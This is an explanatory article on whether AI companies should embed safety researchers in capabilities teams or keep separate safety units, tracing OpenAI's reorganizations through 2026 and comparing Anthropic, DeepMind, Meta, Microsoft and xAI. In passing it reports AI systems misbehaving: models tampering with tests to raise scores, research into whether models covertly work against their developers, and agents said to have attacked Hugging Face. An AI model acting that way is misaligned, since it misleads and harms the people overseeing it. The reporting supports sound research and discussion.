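# Embedding AI Safety Researchers in Capabilities Teams or Keeping a Separate Safety Organization

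## What it means to embed safety staff or keep them separate

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Much of it now happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company can put its safety researchers in the teams that train models and turn them into products, gather them in a unit with its own management, or do some of each. The choice affects how early the researchers learn what the company is building, how much of their advice ends up in the model, and how free they are to argue for delaying a model.

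The choice between embedding safety staff and keeping them separate tends to come up when a company speeds up. In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, reports that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Speed is a common argument for embedding, because when new models come quickly, a safety team that waits for the finished one arrives too late. But a faster schedule is also a reason for separation. The shorter the release cycle, the harder it is for a manager to grant another two weeks of testing, and a researcher whose promotion depends on that manager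 will probably notice.

### The two structures

A capabilities team works to make models more capable or to get them to users. Embedded safety staff are safety researchers who work inside such a team and report to its managers. For example, a safety researcher might be embedded in the team that turns a raw model into an assistant. She goes to its planning meetings, works in the same codebase, and gets her performance review from a manager who is also responsible for the model's scores in programming and mathematics. In the month before a launch, she may do no safety work because the team is short-staffed.

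A separate safety organization is a unit inside the company with its own budget and its own reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. Its researchers work from an agenda that other safety staff drew up, and they have to ask a capabilities team for access when they want to study a new model.

The two arrangements are less distinct than these definitions suggest. Every reporting line in a company ends at the chief executive, so the safety and capabilities lines always meet, though the level at which they meet varies. After the July change at OpenAI, the interim head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reported to Glaese. Glaese's new job covers both research and safety teams, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The safety teams still had their own head, but the two lines now met one level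 above her. Whether to call that embedding is partly a matter of taste. It is more useful to ask what changed for the people concerned, which the word "embedded" is too coarse to describe.

### Five settings behind one word

The term "embedded" covers five things that a company can set independently: where safety staff sit, who manages and promotes them, who pays for their computing power, when they see a model, and whether they have the right to make certain decisions.

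Where researchers sit means not only their desks but also which meetings, chat channels and code they have access to. Being close to a capabilities team in these ways lets a researcher learn things that nobody writes down, such as that last night's training run produced odd behavior or that the team plans to change how it scores programming tasks.

A researcher needs the good opinion of the person she reports to. If she is embedded in a capabilities team, that person is a manager who may care a great deal about safety but also has a launch date to meet. When the two conflict, the manager sets her tasks.

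Safety experiments run on the same specialized chips as training, and companies ration those chips. An embedded researcher draws on her team's allotment, so her experiments compete with the team's attempts to improve the model. A separate safety organization has its own allotment, but the company's leaders decide how large it is.

How early a researcher sees a model determines what her findings can still change. During training, teams save copies of the model, called checkpoints. If she finds a fault in an early checkpoint, the team can train differently, but if she finds it two days before launch, the team has to choose between patching the model and delaying the release.

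A decision right is the formal power to approve, delay or block a training run or a release. It is different from influence, because a researcher everyone listens to may have no decision right. An executive who has one may also be too afraid to ever use it.

These settings tend to occur together because the person who hires a researcher usually also gives her a desk and a budget, but they can vary independently. Even if each had only two positions, there would be thirty-two possible arrangements, and only two of them would be pure types.

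| | Fully embedded | Fully separate | One mixed type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they sit | With the capabilities team | With other safety staff | With the capabilities team |
| Who manages and promotes them | The capabilities team's managers | Safety managers | Safety managers |
| Who pays for their computing power | The capabilities team | The safety organization, from its own budget | The safety organization, from its own budget |
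| When they see a model | From the first checkpoints | When the capabilities team hands it over | From the first checkpoints |
| Decision right | None of their own; the capabilities team's head decides or recommends | The head of safety can approve, delay or block | The head of safety can delay; the chief executive settles disputes |

The mixed type combines the seating and early access of embedding with the other features of separation. Its drawbacks are that the safety organization pays for people who mostly help another team day to day, and that those people have to satisfy two groups. The "fully separate" column describes a strong version of separation. The definition of a separate safety organization covers managers, budget and reporting line but not the decision right, so a unit can be entirely separate and have only the right to give advice.

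A company could just as easily combine the drawbacks, with safety staff who work apart from the capabilities teams, see the model late and still depend on the head of research for their pay. It is hard to tell from outside which arrangement a company has. Even whether a team exists can be disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites both a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its unit for assessing catastrophic risks and the company's reply that the team remains.

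### How a company makes a model, and where safety work enters

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Making one takes roughly four stages, and safety work differs at each.

Model development starts with pretraining. The model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. It processes an enormous body of text and code, assigning probabilities to what the next fragment might be at each point. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(next fragment | preceding text). Because this can take months and a great many chips, the company must first decide whether to train a larger or more capable model at all. This is called a scaling decision, as is the decision to continue a run already under way. Safety staff can advise on scaling decisions,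 keep material such as detailed instructions for making pathogens out of the training data, and test checkpoints.

A pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use because it only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The team trains it on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores can come from people, from another model that stands in for people, or from an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. The choice of score matters a great deal for safety. For example, a model scored on passing tests may learn to tamper with them, even if nobody intended this.

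Evaluation means measuring what the resulting model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone do serious damage. The company then decides whether to release the model, which means making it available to customers or for use inside the company. Internal use counts as release because a model with access to the company's code and systems can do harm before any customer has seen it.

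The order is less tidy in practice. A company may run several rounds of post-training on one pretrained model and ship a version after each, with little time for evaluation in between. The "finished" model that a separate team would like to examine may then exist for only a few days before launch, which is why the timing of access has its own row in the table.

### Four kinds of safety work

People who argue about embedding often have different work in mind. At least four kinds of work are called safety, and they depend on the five settings in different ways.

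Long-term alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend even when the systems become more capable than the people who check them. In one branch, interpretability, researchers try to read a model's internal workings directly. In another, they look for ways people can supervise work they could not have done themselves. This research takes years and belongs to no particular product. Much of it can run on older or smaller models, so early access to the newest checkpoint matters less than it does for other safety work. It needs computing power and people who can stay on a problem through several launches, so a capabilities team under deadline is poorly suited to it. But a group that works apart for years can grow attached to a problem that the rest of the field has left behind, because nobody nearby has a reason to point this out.

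The case for embedding is most natural for training interventions, which are changes to the data, scoring or procedure that make the next model behave better. A researcher who finds that the model flatters users because raters preferred flattering answers might rewrite the scoring to stop it. To do that, she needs permission to change the training code, and the people who own the code need to trust that her change won't damage the model's other abilities. An outsider can recommend the same change, but someone on the team still has to test it, defend it when a benchmark score drops by a point, and keep it in the next version.

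Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help a person build a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out long tasks without supervision. Evaluators first decide what level of ability would be alarming, then build stand-in tasks, because nobody can run the real thing. They try hard to get the model's best performance, using good tools and preferably a version that has not learned to refuse, and report how the result compares with the threshold. Laziness or pressure can do the most damage at the stage of getting the model's best performance. If evaluators don't try hard enough, the result will look reassuring, and readers of the report can't easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or the evaluators failed to draw it out. So evaluators need the skill and access that the capabilities team has, but also enough distance from the team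 that they have no reason to stop trying early. These needs conflict, and I suspect no organizational arrangement satisfies both.

Safeguards limit what users can do with a released model. They include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), monitoring for patterns of misuse, and rules for closing accounts. The work is close to ordinary product engineering. It depends on live product data and a say in how the product works, and it never ends, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

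A company can embed one kind of safety work and keep another separate. For example, it might embed the staff who work on training interventions but keep its evaluations staff separate, so describing the company as embedding its safety staff would be only partly true.

### A research program and an internal watchdog

The four kinds also differ in purpose. Long-term alignment research produces knowledge or methods that somebody can use later. Evaluation for dangerous capabilities is at least partly the job of an internal watchdog, who judges what colleagues are about to do. Outsiders tend to confuse the two. When a company dissolves a "safety team", the public argument is usually about losing a watchdog, even if the team was doing research and never had the power to stop anything.

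A research program needs time, computing power, good people, some freedom to pick its problems, and someone in the capabilities teams who will use its findings. It does not need decision rights, such as the power to delay a launch, and having them could even hurt the program, because colleagues may become guarded around a group with that power.

A safety team that acts as a watchdog can do its job without original ideas, but it needs access to information that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the people it watches. Its staff need to know that an unwelcome finding won't hurt their pay or chances of promotion. The team also needs a threshold for what counts as too dangerous, fixed in advance so that it isn't reargued with each finding. Finally, it needs the authority to make decisions or direct access to someone who has that authority. Other industries have formalized this arrangement by creating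 an independent risk function that oversees the operating teams.

An argument about how to organize safety research often doesn't apply to safety evaluation, and vice versa. "Safety should be everybody's job" is a reasonable argument for spreading researchers through the company, but it doesn't settle who should check the result. Similarly, a company could reasonably set up an independent evaluator because "nobody should grade their own work", but that principle is no reason to keep interpretability research separate from capabilities teams.

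A group that does both safety research and oversight is in a difficult position because it requests chips from the same executives it must tell when a model is not ready. It may lose cooperation on its research if it presses its warnings hard, or it may soften them to protect its research relationships, without anyone having decided that it should. A company can split the two roles between separate groups, but it needs enough skilled people for both, and the people who best understand how a model might misbehave are often the ones trying to fix it.

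### How researchers understand the job

Where a company puts its safety staff may also shape their role orientation, which is how they understand their job, including what it is for and whether the way it has been done is open to question. The concept comes from Van Maanen and Schein's theory of how newcomers learn their roles, in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a 1977 working paper published in 1979. A person with a custodial orientation accepts the job as predecessors handed it down and tries to do it well. A person with an innovative orientation is ready to change how the job is done or, more radically, what it is for. For example, a new evaluator may be hired to run a fixed set of tests before each launch and file a report. With a custodial orientation, she runs the tests carefully and files on time. With an innovative one, she asks whether the tests still measure the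 danger, and perhaps whether her job should start before the company uses the model internally. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, ties innovation to what Schein had earlier called creative individualism, in which a newcomer accepts only the norms that the organization cannot do without. She considers rebels as unlikely to innovate as conformists, because rebels are too busy fighting the system. A custodial orientation is better for a safeguard that has to work the same way every time. In the theory as Epstein describes it, newcomers who learn informally and one-to-one tend to take on their trainer's orientation, and a company largely chooses who trains them when it chooses between embedding and separation.

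## Where AI companies have placed their safety staff since 2023

Since 2023 OpenAI has had at least five units working on safety, several of them at the same time, so news that it has closed a safety team usually refers to one unit among several. Safety Systems, which works on models that are about to be released, has lasted through all the changes so far. Lilian Weng headed it until 2024, when she left to co-found another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded her. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, his work covered model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Some of the people who changed the models therefore had the same boss as some of the people who tested them.

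### Superalignment, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. It gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The team therefore had both its own agenda and a leader in senior management, which is unusual for a research group and made its position depend a good deal on Sutskever.

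In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned a couple of days later (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members to other research teams.

The closest thing to a headcount comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and that about 16 remained. These figures cover AGI safety staff across the company, not just the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo had called the race to build AGI reckless. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific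 approach to risk.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, a team that advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. He resigned in October 2024 and OpenAI closed the team. Part of its work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. Brundage did not specify where the rest of the team would go, according to Fortune (2024). The closure took away advice to executives on policy and preparation, whereas the end of Superalignment had broken up a technical research program.

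On September 25, 2024, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team at OpenAI. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced her departure the same day, which is probably why the new team got little attention. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven members and was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a more technical description from OpenAI, which said the team worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

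If Platformer is right about Mission Alignment's purpose, The Next Web overstates the connection by calling it the successor to Superalignment. Mission Alignment came four months later and had a similar name, but with seven people and a remit to promote the company's mission, it could hardly have continued a research program that OpenAI had once promised a fifth of its computing power.

OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026, after about 16 months, and confirmed to TechCrunch that it had given the team's members other roles. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". In July 2026, he told colleagues he was leaving after nine years.

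### Preparedness before the dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness team came closest to acting as an internal watchdog. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, set it up in 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks before release. In 2024 OpenAI moved him to a different job in its research organization, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela headed the team after him. By April 2025 he had left the post and, after years in management, become what he called an intern on a team working on healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in writing the successor to the preparedness framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model's abilities are dangerous. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had recently placed all safety governance under its Safety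 Advisory Group, a committee that Sandhini Agarwal chaired. From then on, at least on paper, separate bodies handled testing the models and governing the response to the tests.

Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, becoming at least its third head in under three years. Each new head has to learn which executives will listen and which colleagues will hand over a model on time. The turnover may have affected the team as much as its place in the organization did, but no one can separate the two effects using the public record.

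### The merger of July 2026

Mia Glaese was vice president of research and head of alignment before the July 2026 merger put OpenAI's safety teams under her. Maxwell Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, reported that Heidecke told staff he was leaving in the same week, and that his departure followed the reorganization. Neither Heidecke nor OpenAI has publicly said that he left because of it. Saachi Jain, Heidecke's interim replacement, had already led safety teams at OpenAI.

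Glaese already ran alignment, and the merger also put her in charge of the groups that work on safety closer to release. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. A safety concern that starts in Jain's group therefore now passes through two research executives before it reaches Altman, unless someone bypasses them. Chen told staff that he wanted safety to be involved earlier in decisions about models.

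Reports differed on whether OpenAI would keep the post of head of safety. Engadget wrote that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace it, while The Next Web said that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke. By August 18 an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

The Next Web also calls the merger the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had folded its safety organization into a structure under a research lead. If the first time was the end of Superalignment in May 2024, the gap was 26 months. The 2026 change was also larger. In 2024 OpenAI spread the members of one research team among other research teams, while in 2026 it moved a set of safety teams, with their own head, under a research executive.

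The change came just after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed more worrying forms of misaligned behavior than earlier models. The same week, Achiam and Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of applications, announced that they were leaving or stepping down. Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, also left the company in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cites a Wired report that the reorganization of the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models was messy and still under way in August.

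### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. Several outlets repeated the story. On August 18 OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Its spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

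After OpenAI's denial, Engadget gave its article a new headline, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and apologized for inaccurate information. Engadget's understanding is that the only change to the team is that Scandinaro no longer heads it. The Next Web kept its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and added a note about the denial above it. In the note, The Next Web points out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputes the arrangement of subject leads.

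Both sides agree that Scandinaro stopped running Preparedness, that senior people are now responsible for separate subjects, and that the work continues. The Next Web reports that nobody appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro remains at OpenAI and works on the implications of self-improving AI.

The remaining dispute is partly about what "team" means. OpenAI still has a safety team in the sense of people who report to the same executive and work on related problems. To have a team with its own head, whose job is to weigh a model's risks together, OpenAI would have to name Scandinaro's successor or say that Jain does the job herself. It did neither in its August 18 statement, nor did it name the subject leads.

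The two accounts may also describe different things. The Financial Times wrote that the leads work inside existing teams, and OpenAI wrote that they report to Jain. Both can be true of the same person. The Next Web's original article went further and placed the leads "inside the teams shipping the product". That conflicts with OpenAI's statement if it means that product managers set the leads' tasks and pay, but not if it only means that the leads spend their days with those teams. The public statements don't make clear which is the case, and the difference matters to a researcher who has found something alarming in a model two weeks before launch.

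The timing drew attention because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a widely used repository of AI models, in July. Early in August, after the reported breakup, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's abilities in cyberattacks. The Next Web notes that this sequence doesn't prove a connection, and that OpenAI had not said who decided on the slowdown. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether the new arrangement works, since the decision might have been made by someone the change didn't affect.

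### Why counts of disbanded teams differ

Press reports of August 2026 often say that OpenAI has now dissolved three safety teams, but the three are not always the same.

| Report | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Preparedness | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo, July 2026 | Disbanded | Only its leader's exit | Disbanded | Not listed | None |
| The Next Web, July 2026 | Disbanded | Disbanded | Disbanded | Not listed | None, but it lists three |
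| The Next Web, August 2026 | Disbanded | Disbanded | Not listed | Disbanded | Three |
| Adnkronos, August 2026 | Disbanded | Disbanded | Disbanded | Disbanded | Three, though it names four |

The Next Web counted three closures in both months because it dropped Mission Alignment from its list when it added Preparedness. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, from the Italian news agency Adnkronos, includes Mission Alignment but still calls Preparedness the third team to close. The most defensible count is three undisputed closures (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment) and a fourth, Preparedness, which OpenAI denies.

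Other tallies count people. Gizmodo's timeline combines the two, listing five departing leaders and two disbanded teams. One of the five is Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health safety and left about a year after Brundage. Her exit was unrelated to the closing of a team. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* counts Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, depending on how one counts. Adding Agarwal would raise the number further, as would adding Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, if ethics counts as safety. Bakalar's exit after less than a year came to light in August.

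Counts of closed teams and counts of departures also measure different things. A company that closes a team is deliberately changing its structure, but people leave for many reasons, including better offers, illness and disagreement, and a structure can stay the same while everyone in it changes. Neither count includes new units or transfers into safety work, so neither shows whether OpenAI had more or fewer people working on safety in 2026 than in 2023. That comparison would require headcounts, and few are public apart from Kokotajlo's estimate and the figure of seven people in Mission Alignment.

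### OpenAI since September 2026

David Robinson left OpenAI in late September. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of the Safety Systems team, a title that Mint also gives to Heidecke in its list of departures. Robinson worked on safety transparency, including the system cards that describe what OpenAI's models can do and how they behave. Jain was the head of safety by then, so Robinson's exit was a loss for the safety organization but did not change its reporting line. A month before leaving, Robinson wrote that things at OpenAI were changing by the day, "but I do not know whether we are changing fast enough".

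In the autumn OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, published in October, reports that around the same time OpenAI ran a pilot in which staff of METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The pilot went beyond OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, started in April, which invites outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company.

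ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that by November OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research will study selected models, including some unreleased ones, to see whether they could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and examine models during training.

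These are embedded outside assessors, researchers who work inside an AI company to evaluate it but are employed by another organization. OpenAI says that, depending on the evaluation, they get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the engineers who did the work. Their own employers set their pay and promotion, so they have the seating and early access of embedded staff but report to managers outside OpenAI. The four agreements differ in how independent their purposes are. ITPro reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to technical help than to oversight, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September.

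Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that OpenAI also broke up its robotics team in November, moving the research to Chen and the applied and hardware work to President Greg Brockman's organization. Altman had told employees to abandon "side quests" as the company prepared for a stock market listing. The robotics breakup makes it harder to read the safety changes as evidence of hostility to safety in particular. Those changes could still do harm, because a safety team, unlike a robotics team, has a duty to tell the rest of the company when its product isn't ready.

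### Anthropic

Anthropic has a distinct Alignment team that also helps make the product. According to the company's page *Alignment*, the team's researchers develop methods, practice environments and datasets for training Claude, Anthropic's model, to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they work on the character Claude presents to users. They also test models under a broad range of circumstances and manage the risks of unexpected behavior. In October 2026 the team published a report on unintended actions Claude had taken during evaluations and in use inside the company.

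This arrangement combines the two types. The team has its own name and agenda, as a separate safety organization would, but it also does some post-training, which is normally a capabilities team's work. One member can write the data that shapes Claude's behavior, and another can then test the result. That probably makes it easy to turn a finding into a fix, but it also means that some evaluators are judging the work of close colleagues, which outside assessors are supposed to avoid.

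Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, is responsible for technical research, model evaluation and reducing risks from advanced AI, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). He worked on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power, and developed constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written set of principles. Kaplan, who is just below the chief executive, therefore oversees both evaluation and technical research at Anthropic, much as Chen does at OpenAI. His role suggests that he also oversees Hubinger's work, but it doesn't show how many managers are between them.

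Anthropic houses its research on society in a separate unit, the Anthropic Institute, headed by co-founder Jack Clark. The institute studies the economic and social effects of advanced AI, its governance, and the risks of developing it. Some of this work overlaps with what AGI Readiness did at OpenAI before its economics work went to the chief economist. Having a founder in charge may protect the institute from reorganization for as long as he stays. OpenAI's chief scientist once protected Superalignment in the same way.

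In October 2026, Anthropic also agreed to give staff of METR, an outside assessor, what it called "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic's employees should share information with METR's staff except in a few categories. One is model architectures, the internal designs of the models, which Anthropic considers at high risk of leaking. Assessors can therefore learn a great deal about how a model behaves and how Anthropic tests it, but less about how Anthropic built it.

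### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging its two main AI research groups, created an organization called AI Safety and Alignment in February 2024. Led by Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher from the University of California, Berkeley, it combined researchers working on the long-term alignment of AGI with staff doing safety training for Gemini, Google's family of models. Safety staff had their own managers, and their work ranged from research not tied to a product to changes in the next release. This structure resembles Anthropic's Alignment team more than OpenAI's series of specialized units.

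Responsible-AI teams have an older and slightly different history, because they mostly worked on matters such as fairness, privacy and the effects of products on particular groups of users. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the company, so it mainly lost the people who had helped product teams put such rules into practice. In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that builds its generative AI products, which is embedding in the plain sense of the word.

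In the table below, the rows for OpenAI and Anthropic describe the second half of 2026. The others date from 2023 and early 2024 and show only what those companies chose at the time.

| Company | Structure | Whom safety reports to | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety teams inside the research organization, with subject leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks; assessors from four outside organizations | Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen | July and August 2026; outside assessors, November 2026 |
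| Anthropic | An Alignment team that both trains and tests Claude; a separate institute for social effects and governance; METR staff with access similar to employees' | Evan Hubinger leads alignment science; Jared Kaplan's remit covers evaluation and risk reduction | September to November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | One organization for long-term alignment research and the safety training of Gemini | Anca Dragan | February 2024 |
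| Meta | Most of the former Responsible AI team inside the generative AI product group | Managers of that group | November 2023 |
| Microsoft | A central office that sets rules, without the former ethics and society team | The Office of Responsible AI for the rules; product managers for how their teams apply them | March 2023 |

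## The case for embedding safety researchers in capabilities teams

Mark Chen put OpenAI's safety teams under a research executive in July 2026 because, he wrote in a memo that PYMNTS quotes, "the demands on safety continue to increase" as training and release speed up. A safety team outside the research organization has to arrange access, computing power and meetings again for every model, so these arrangements take more time as the company makes more models. In a separate statement to Wired, Chen said he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He did not specify whether a safety researcher with that role could stop a launch or only advise on it.

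Chen had been responsible for both subjects for over a year. According to OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), his job was to push the frontier "in capability and safety". He makes a similar argument about research in general. According to Dataconomy, he told the Financial Times that OpenAI's science improves when researchers see their work in use, because they get feedback sooner. He said this after OpenAI wound down several projects outside language models.

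Ilya Sutskever moved to an integrated approach after working on a separate safety team, Superalignment. In June 2024, about a month after leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, an AI system more capable than people. In its founding statement, the company describes working on "safety and capabilities in tandem" and plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It also promises to insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure, and Fortune (2025) reported that it still had no product ready for market in February 2025. Researchers there could work side by side without a launch date to meet. Chen's reason for the merger at OpenAI was its frequent launches, so Safe Superintelligence's example supports his case only weakly.

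In February 2026, Elon Musk defended a more radical arrangement at his AI company, xAI. After former employees complained that xAI no longer had a safety team, Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and dismissed safety teams as "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". Chen keeps safety specialists and moves them closer to the people who train models, while Musk's reply suggests that a company doesn't need a safety department. People use the same arguments for both positions, but evidence for one doesn't always support the other.

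### What training settles, and who knows about it

The usual argument for embedding is that the training data and scoring rules determine how a model behaves. A classifier added later can block a bad answer, but the model still tends to produce it. Safety researchers who want to change that tendency therefore need a say while the capabilities team is choosing the data and scoring rules.

This argument works best for faults in the model's own conduct, such as flattery, cheating on tasks or hiding mistakes. It is weaker for misuse, because engineers can add a classifier in the last weeks before launch that blocks requests for pathogen instructions, even if the model knows the answer. Another round of post-training can also change some bad habits late in the process. Supporters of embedding can reasonably argue that late fixes tend to take more work and have shallower effects, but they sometimes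 go too far and claim that nobody can add safety at the end.

Supporters also argue that embedding gives safety researchers access to what the training team knows. An evaluator on another team mostly sees the model's answers, while the training team knows which dataset it added last week, which scoring rule it replaced after a failed run, and which tests the model has already practiced on. If a model does well on a safety test, the outside evaluator may not be able to tell whether it learned the intended behavior or only how to pass the test. An embedded researcher can look at the training data to find out.

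Colleagues may also take safety concerns more seriously when they come from someone on their own team. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that colleagues will find it harder to dismiss an engineer who worries about catastrophe than a safety specialist with the same worry. The commenter adds that safety departments may not learn about all the capabilities work in their own company. This is plausible, though the commenter gives no examples. The training team's knowledge also has a drawback, because the people who know a scoring rule best often wrote it and may be slow to suspect that it is flawed.

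### Faster fixes

Chen's remark about feedback applies to safety work. When a separate team finds a fault, it writes a report, asks for a meeting, waits for someone on the capabilities team to make the change, and then retests the model. An embedded researcher can often make the change herself. Faster rounds help because first fixes often fail. If one round of finding, fixing and retesting took a separate team three weeks and an embedded researcher three days, a ten-week training run would allow the separate team three rounds and the embedded researcher more than twenty.

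Fast rounds also give a team more chances to pass a safety test by luck, a drawback that supporters mention less often. If each useless fix has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 14 percent after three useless fixes (1 − 0.95³) and about 64 percent after twenty (1 − 0.95²⁰). A team that keeps adjusting the model until it gets a good result may therefore honestly mistake luck for progress. To prevent this, the company needs a test that the team has never seen, kept by someone outside the team.

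### Making safety everyone's job

Musk argues that if a company has a safety department, its engineers may assume that safety is the department's problem, whereas without one, each engineer has to think about the harm a change could do. Embedding could have a similar but milder effect, since engineers who hear a colleague raise safety questions every week may start to raise them too. The commenter on Ellen's essay makes the related point that people's beliefs in an organization tend to converge, so a few persuasive worriers can shift the whole group.

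The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, agrees with Musk that safety should be everyone's job but thinks a company still needs a dedicated team. He points out that everyone in a company is also partly responsible for security, testing and recruiting, and companies still hire specialists for those. Musk had written that neither Tesla nor SpaceX, two other companies he runs, has a safety team. According to thezvi, Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. If he is right, Musk's best examples are companies that combine shared responsibility with specialists.

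Two former xAI employees anonymously told The Verge that the company did little or no safety work, and one said engineers sent changes straight to the live product, for a long time without human review. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* adds that Grok, xAI's model, had generated sexualized images of children. In July 2025, xAI released its new flagship model, Grok 4, without publishing any account of its safety testing (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Devin Kim, a former engineer, is suing xAI, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety problems (Bloomberg, 2026, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*).

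The accounts agree with each other and count against the idea that shared responsibility can replace specialists, though anonymous former employees may have grievances and Kim's claims are so far only allegations. They are much weaker evidence against embedding, because xAI seems to have lost its safety specialists rather than moved them into other teams. Kim's allegation also suggests that if everyone is responsible for safety, ordinary engineers must be able to raise concerns without risking their jobs.

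xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has since moved closer to embedding in the usual sense. SpaceXSI's *Member of Technical Staff* is a job advertisement for a product safety engineer on Imagine, the team that makes Grok's image and video tools. Musk himself no longer seems to think that a developer's own staff are enough. In July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported, he proposed that leading AI companies review each other's most advanced models before release.

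### A faulty reward, found in week two or week ten

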